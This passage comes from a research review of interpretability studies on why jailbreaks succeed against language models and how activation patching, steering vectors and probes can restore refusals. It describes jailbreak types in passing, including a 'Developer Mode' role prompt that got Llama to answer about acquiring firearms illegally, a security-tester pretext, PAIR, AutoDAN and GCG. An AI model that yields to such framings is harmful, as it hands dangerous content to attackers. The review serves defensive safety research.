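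The most important baseline is the refusal margin at the end of the wrapped run. A wrapped prompt with a low margin is more likely to succeed, and it also tends to show a large patching effect, because the effect is the patched margin minus the original one. Patching could therefore appear to predict success only because its formula contains the original margin. To show that any of the three measurements is useful, a researcher would have to test whether adding it improves predictions based on the margin, the text of the prompt and the attack family's usual success rate.

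The test set should contain new requests, whole families of attack that were absent from training, and many more successes than earlier studies had. With 27 successes, the interval for the main result of Luo and colleagues was 0.23 wide, and halving that width would take about four times as many successes and failures. An AUROC among only wrapped harmful prompts would show whether a measurement predicts success and not just intent. The share of successes blocked at a fixed false-positive rate would show whether the measurement could work as a filter.

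Patching would be impractical in a live filter because an operator doesn't have the plain version of an attacker's request. Researchers could use it in a study to test whether the layers that best predict a jailbreak's success are also those where restoring the plain request's activation brings back a refusal.

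## Causal tests of successful jailbreaks

Suppose Llama refuses a plain question about lock picking but answers it when the user claims to be a security tester. A measurement that predicts this success must distinguish the prompt from jailbreak prompts that fail. A restoration test instead starts with a jailbreak that is known to work. The researcher changes the model's activations on the successful prompt until the model refuses again. The changes needed to restore the refusal are a candidate explanation of why the jailbreak worked.

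If every wrapper lowers a harm feature by the same amount, the feature can't predict which wrappers work, but raising it might still restore refusals.

### LOCA, a search for the fewest changes

*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (May 2026) introduces LOCA, a restoration method that combines the three kinds of measurement. It uses sparse autoencoder features as the readout, gradients to rank possible changes, and patches to make those changes.

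Each pair consists of a refused request and a successful rewrite from Kirch and colleagues' collection of attacks. For one pair and one layer, LOCA does the following:

1. Match the tokens. Rewrites are usually longer, so LOCA repeats tokens of the original request until the lengths agree. The formatting tokens at the end of the two prompts already correspond.
2. Compare the model's predictions for the first token of the reply, using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.
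3. For every token and every feature, estimate how much the divergence would change if that feature had its value from the refused run.
4. Make the change with the largest predicted reduction, leaving the rest of the activation as it was.
5. Recompute the gradients and repeat, up to 20 times.

The estimate in step 3 is attribution patching along a single direction v of length 1:

predicted change = (∇KL · v) × ((h_original − h_jailbreak) · v)

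For example, if the divergence falls by 2 per unit along v, and the refused prompt's activation lies 1.5 units further along v, the predicted change is −3. On Llama, predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.81 over 28,000 patches. The largest errors were at layer 3, the earliest layer tested.

| Model | Layer from which refusal generally returned | Average number of patches |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 | 6–8 |
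| Gemma-3-27B | 36 | 9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22 | 10 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10 | 12 |

A pair that still isn't refused after 20 patches counts as needing 20, so the average number of patches is too low at layers where some pairs fail.

The two baselines are adapted from earlier methods. One ranks features by their effect on a refusal direction, and the other by their effect on the probabilities of the two competing first tokens. Both average or add up the gradients over all tokens and choose the 20 changes in advance. Even with all 20 changes, the baselines often failed to restore refusal.

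This comparison somewhat favours LOCA, because LOCA directly minimises a measure also used to score the methods. The baselines were also designed to find features that matter for refusal in general, rather than to repair individual prompts. But LOCA's design does help. In a separate test on Gemma-2, versions that averaged the gradients over tokens, or didn't recompute them after each patch, performed worse. Recomputing is also fast, since 20 patches took about 7 seconds, compared with 2 for the baselines.

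### What the first token misses

LOCA counts a refusal as restored when the most likely first token matches the first token of the original refusal. If the refusal and the jailbroken reply start the same way, this measure can count a refusal as restored when nothing has changed. One jailbreak asked for several pieces of writing under Roman numerals, so the harmful reply began with "I", just like "I cannot". In another case, the model refused in its first sentence and then complied. The two replies had the same first word in 102 of 1,018 pairs (10%) on Llama and 82 of 1,504 (5.5%) on Gemma-2.

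The researchers therefore generated full replies for 50 of the Llama pairs and used HarmBench's automatic judge to assess them. At every layer tested, fewer jailbreaks still succeeded after LOCA's patches than after either baseline's. This supports the ranking of the methods, but the replies were generated after all 20 patches, so the check doesn't show that six to eight patches are enough for a full refusal. Because the judge looks for harmful content, it would also count a garbled reply as a failed jailbreak, even though the model hadn't refused.

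For models that reason before they answer, the first token may be even less informative. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) inserted an argument that a request was harmful into the reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model then refused all seven harmless requests tested. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the decision to refuse can still change well after the prompt ends.

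### What the patches explain

In one case study, a jailbreak told Llama that it was in a privileged "Developer Mode", and the model answered a question about acquiring firearms illegally. Two patches at layer 11 restored the first token of the refusal. One raised a feature that responds to harmful requests, and the other lowered a feature that responds to requests for computer code. The divergence was 0.77 after the first patch and 0.04 after the second. The LOCA paper concludes that the jailbreak had suppressed a signal of harm and made the request resemble a harmless coding task.

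This explanation is plausible, but the same prompt was much harder to interpret at layer 3. That layer required five patches, involving features for generic text, newsletters and chemical companies. The last patch raised a feature that usually responds to harmless questions, and the researchers acknowledge that they probably misinterpreted this feature.

LOCA chooses from tens of millions of token-feature pairs in a prompt of this length. A small set that restores refusal is sufficient for that prompt, but other sets might work just as well, and the search isn't guaranteed to find the smallest.

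It also isn't clear that the patches work by bringing back information about harm. Matching the tokens at random restored refusal about as well as matching them in order. The researchers suggest that most tokens in a harmful request carry a similar safety signal. The patches may instead mainly remove the wrapper's influence, which almost any token from the plain request could do. At layer 3 in the case study, four of the five patches lowered a feature.

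A wrong-source control, which takes the new feature values from a plain harmless question such as the one about the melon, could distinguish these explanations. If refusal still returned, the patches would be working by removing the wrapper's influence, much as random numbers corrected misled answers in Tai's maths experiments. LOCA's evaluation doesn't include this control or test whether the patches also make the model refuse harmless requests.

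### One direction for many jailbreaks

LOCA finds a separate set of changes for each prompt. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, instead looked for one change that works against many kinds of jailbreak. They argue that different jailbreaks may exploit a common mechanism.

In a 2024 preprint, Ball and colleagues studied 25 kinds of jailbreak, using 352 harmful requests and four chat models. For each effective kind, they averaged the difference between activations with and without the jailbreak, measured at the last token of the instruction in a middle layer. They then subtracted this "jailbreak vector" at every token while the model answered prompts that had previously succeeded, including prompts that used other kinds of jailbreak.

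Subtracting a jailbreak vector left only 0–14% of the jailbreaks successful, depending on the vector and the model. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left 57–71% successful. Even a vector from GCG, an attack that appends meaningless strings of characters, stopped every jailbreak in the three models where it was tested.

This is causal evidence that one change can restore refusal against quite different attacks. The random control also stopped 29–43% of the jailbreaks, so disruption accounts for part of the effect. Some of those replies were cut short, whereas the jailbreak vectors mostly produced clear refusals.

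A vector computed this way contains everything that changes when a wrapper is added, such as the extra length and instructions. Its success against other attacks could therefore come from making a wrapped prompt look like a plain one. A matched control would compute the vector from the same wrappers on harmless requests. If subtracting this control vector worked equally well, the shared direction would represent wrapping in general rather than a loss of perceived harm.

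Ball and colleagues examined harm separately, but this part of their evidence is correlational. They computed a harmfulness vector from pairs of harmful and harmless questions and measured its cosine similarity to the activations from successful jailbreaks. Effective jailbreaks generally had lower similarity in most of the models, but the size of the reduction was not clearly related to how well a jailbreak worked.

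Cosine similarity can also fall when the component along the harmfulness vector stays the same. An activation of length 10 with a component of 3 along that vector has a similarity of 0.30. If the wrapper adds unrelated content that increases the length to 15 but leaves the component at 3, the similarity falls to 0.20. This might not affect a model that depends on the size of the component. Raising only the component in successful jailbreaks would test whether its reduction contributes to their success.

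### Probe scores and the components behind them

He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakLens*, connected harm probes to the attention heads and MLP layers that favour agreement or refusal. They studied seven jailbreak methods on five Llama and Vicuna models. For each jailbreak prompt x, they compared the probability that a probe calls the prompt safe with an "activation shift":

ΔA = [S₊(x) − S₊(safe prompts)] + [S₋(harmful prompts) − S₋(x)]

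S₊ is the activity of the components that favour agreement, and S₋ is the activity of those that favour refusal. The shift is large when a jailbreak strengthens the first group and weakens the second. He et al. report a strong, consistent correlation between this shift and the probe's score.

The two measurements are not independent, so some correlation would be expected even if neither quantity affected the reply. The components write into the residual stream, which is the probe's input. The researchers also used the probe's own direction to choose the words that identify the components, such as "Sure" and "cannot". They call the components' scores "causal effects" in the paper's algorithm, but calculate them by projecting each component's output onto those words, without changing anything in the model.

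In Llama-2-7B, the probes classified most jailbreaks as safe in roughly the first ten layers, though the probes only became highly accurate at about layer 10. In later layers, the results differed by attack. The probes still classified prompts that hid the request in a nested story or a programming task as safe, but they increasingly classified prompts from AutoDAN and PAIR, two automated attacks, as harmful. If the AutoDAN and PAIR prompts nevertheless produced harmful replies, hiding the harm can't fully explain why jailbreaks work. This evidence is correlational, because the researchers didn't change the harm signal to see whether the reply changed too.

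### Restoring a single feature

An activation might also be missing a feature that would normally support refusal. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (Swain and Dutta, October 2026) studies "suppressed" safety features, which the prompt would normally activate but which other active features push below their threshold. A tool that lists only active features can't distinguish a suppressed feature from one that is irrelevant to the prompt.

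Swain and Dutta used PAIR to rewrite refused requests until the models complied, then compared 30 safety features, ten in each of three chat models, before and after. Activation fell in 20 features, and estimated suppression rose in 19 of those. This is consistent with suppression causing the fall, but the rewrites changed the whole prompt, so they don't isolate its effect. In Gemma-3-4B, the feature whose removal most often broke refusal became 16% more active under the attack. A jailbreak may therefore succeed without suppressing a feature that the model needs for refusal.

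The restoration test used 182 successful rewrites and ten features in Gemma-2-2B. Setting one feature back to its value from the refused prompt restored refusal in 27 cases (14.8%). Weakening the features that suppressed it didn't reliably restore refusal either. By contrast, switching off one of the ten features on a refused prompt often ended the refusal.

Swain and Dutta conclude that refusal depends on several features together, so a single feature can be necessary for refusal without being sufficient to restore it.

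The 14.8% is a poor measure of what happens when a suppressed feature is restored, however, because most of the ten features had not lost activation on the jailbreak prompt:

| Average activation on the jailbreak prompt | Number of features | Refusals restored, by feature |
|---|---|---|
| Lower than on the refused prompt | 3 | 10%, 20%, 25% |
| Unchanged | 2 | 0%, 10% |
| Higher | 5 | 5.6%, 5.6%, 10%, 20%, 30% |

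Five features had risen, so restoring their original averages meant turning them down, and one of these five had the highest restoration rate. Some of the features act mainly while the model writes its reply, so averages over the prompt leave out some of their activity. Without a rate for randomly chosen features, it is hard to know whether even 14.8% reflects the features' role in safety.

Gemma-2-2B is also a base model. It mostly "refuses" by deflecting or repeating the prompt, and the automatic judges agreed less about its refusals than about those of a chat model. The experiment would need to be repeated on a chat model to show that single features rarely restore refusal there too.

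LOCA's results are compatible with several features acting together, since it usually needed more than one patch. Its numbers can't be compared directly with Swain and Dutta's, because LOCA changes a feature at one token and checks the first word of the reply, while Swain and Dutta changed a feature throughout the reply and judged the full text.

### When the model commits to refusing

Restoration could also depend on the layer. In September 2026, Reblitz-Richardson tested this with matched harmful and harmless requests, such as one about embezzling an employer's funds and another about managing them honestly. Patching activations between the two runs can add or remove harmful content. The test measured how far the model's state moved along a refusal direction, not whether the reply changed.

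In Llama-3.1-8B, removing harmful content reduced the refusal signal at layers 8, 12 and 14. At layer 16, which the paper calls the "read layer", the change was only −0.014, with a 95% interval from −0.084 to 0.052. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that Llama's refusal is determined before layer 16. Despite the layer's name, harm may not be most readable there, so the result doesn't directly compare the best layer for a probe with the best layer for an intervention.

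By layer 16 in Llama, removing the evidence of harm no longer reliably weakened a refusal, but adding harmful content still increased the refusal signal by 0.142 (0.086 to 0.212). Restoring refusal after a jailbreak is closer to adding evidence than to removing it, so a repair at layer 16 might still work. However, none of these requests was a jailbreak, and a jailbreak wrapper could change the layer at which removing evidence stops reliably weakening refusal.

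Different models also seem to use different information when they refuse. In OLMo-3-7B, the refusal signal depended mainly on a single harm direction. Adding more moral content to the patch increased its effect on the model's moral judgments but not on refusal. In Llama at layer 12, patching the broader moral content reproduced 85% of the full effect on refusal, while patching the harm direction alone reproduced 59%. This contrast is tentative because the OLMo result rests on 42 pairs of requests, and the interval for the difference between judgment and refusal included zero. If further tests confirm it, the same jailbreak may have to interfere with different information in different models.

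### A shared mechanism or many?

Different jailbreaks may all succeed by changing the same internal signal, perhaps by making the request seem less harmful. Alternatively, a role-play prompt and a misspelled one may get past refusal in different ways, in which case each needs its own explanation.

Ball and colleagues' steering experiment is the strongest evidence that jailbreaks have something in common, but even a vector that works against every attack doesn't show that the attacks share a cause. If separate detectors feed one refusal stage, as in the design that Khindkar and Povarova considered, strengthening that stage will restore refusal whichever detector the jailbreak disrupted.

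The evidence that all jailbreaks work by hiding a request's harmfulness from the model is weaker still. Besides the differences that He and colleagues found between attacks, the LOCA paper cites earlier work in which a model still represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks. It also cites causal evidence from 2025 that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. A jailbreak could therefore weaken refusal directly while the model still represents the request as harmful.

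Attack-specific mechanisms could also explain why Kirch and colleagues' probes transferred poorly between kinds of attack, though there are other possible causes. LOCA's separate explanations don't settle whether the mechanisms are attack-specific either, because the method searches from scratch for each prompt and could return different features each time even if one common change would have worked for all the prompts. Swain and Dutta used only PAIR for their matched prompts, so they can't show whether other attacks suppress the same features.

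The most likely explanation at present is that jailbreaks have several causes that weaken a partly shared refusal stage. LOCA's choice of tokens in Llama weakly supports this. In early layers, it mostly changed tokens in the user's request, which differ between attacks. By layer 15, it more often changed the formatting tokens that all prompts share. The support is weak because information about the request must reach the end of the prompt to affect the reply, whatever the mechanism.

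Researchers could test the account by finding the changes that restore refusal for one role-play prompt, then applying them to other role-play prompts and to attacks that use altered spelling or long lists of examples. They would judge the full replies and check that the model still answers harmless requests written in the same formats. If changes at early layers restored refusal only within one family of attack, while changes at later layers worked across families, that would be good evidence that the attacks have separate causes but share a final stage. If the early-layer changes also worked across families, a single shared mechanism would be more likely.
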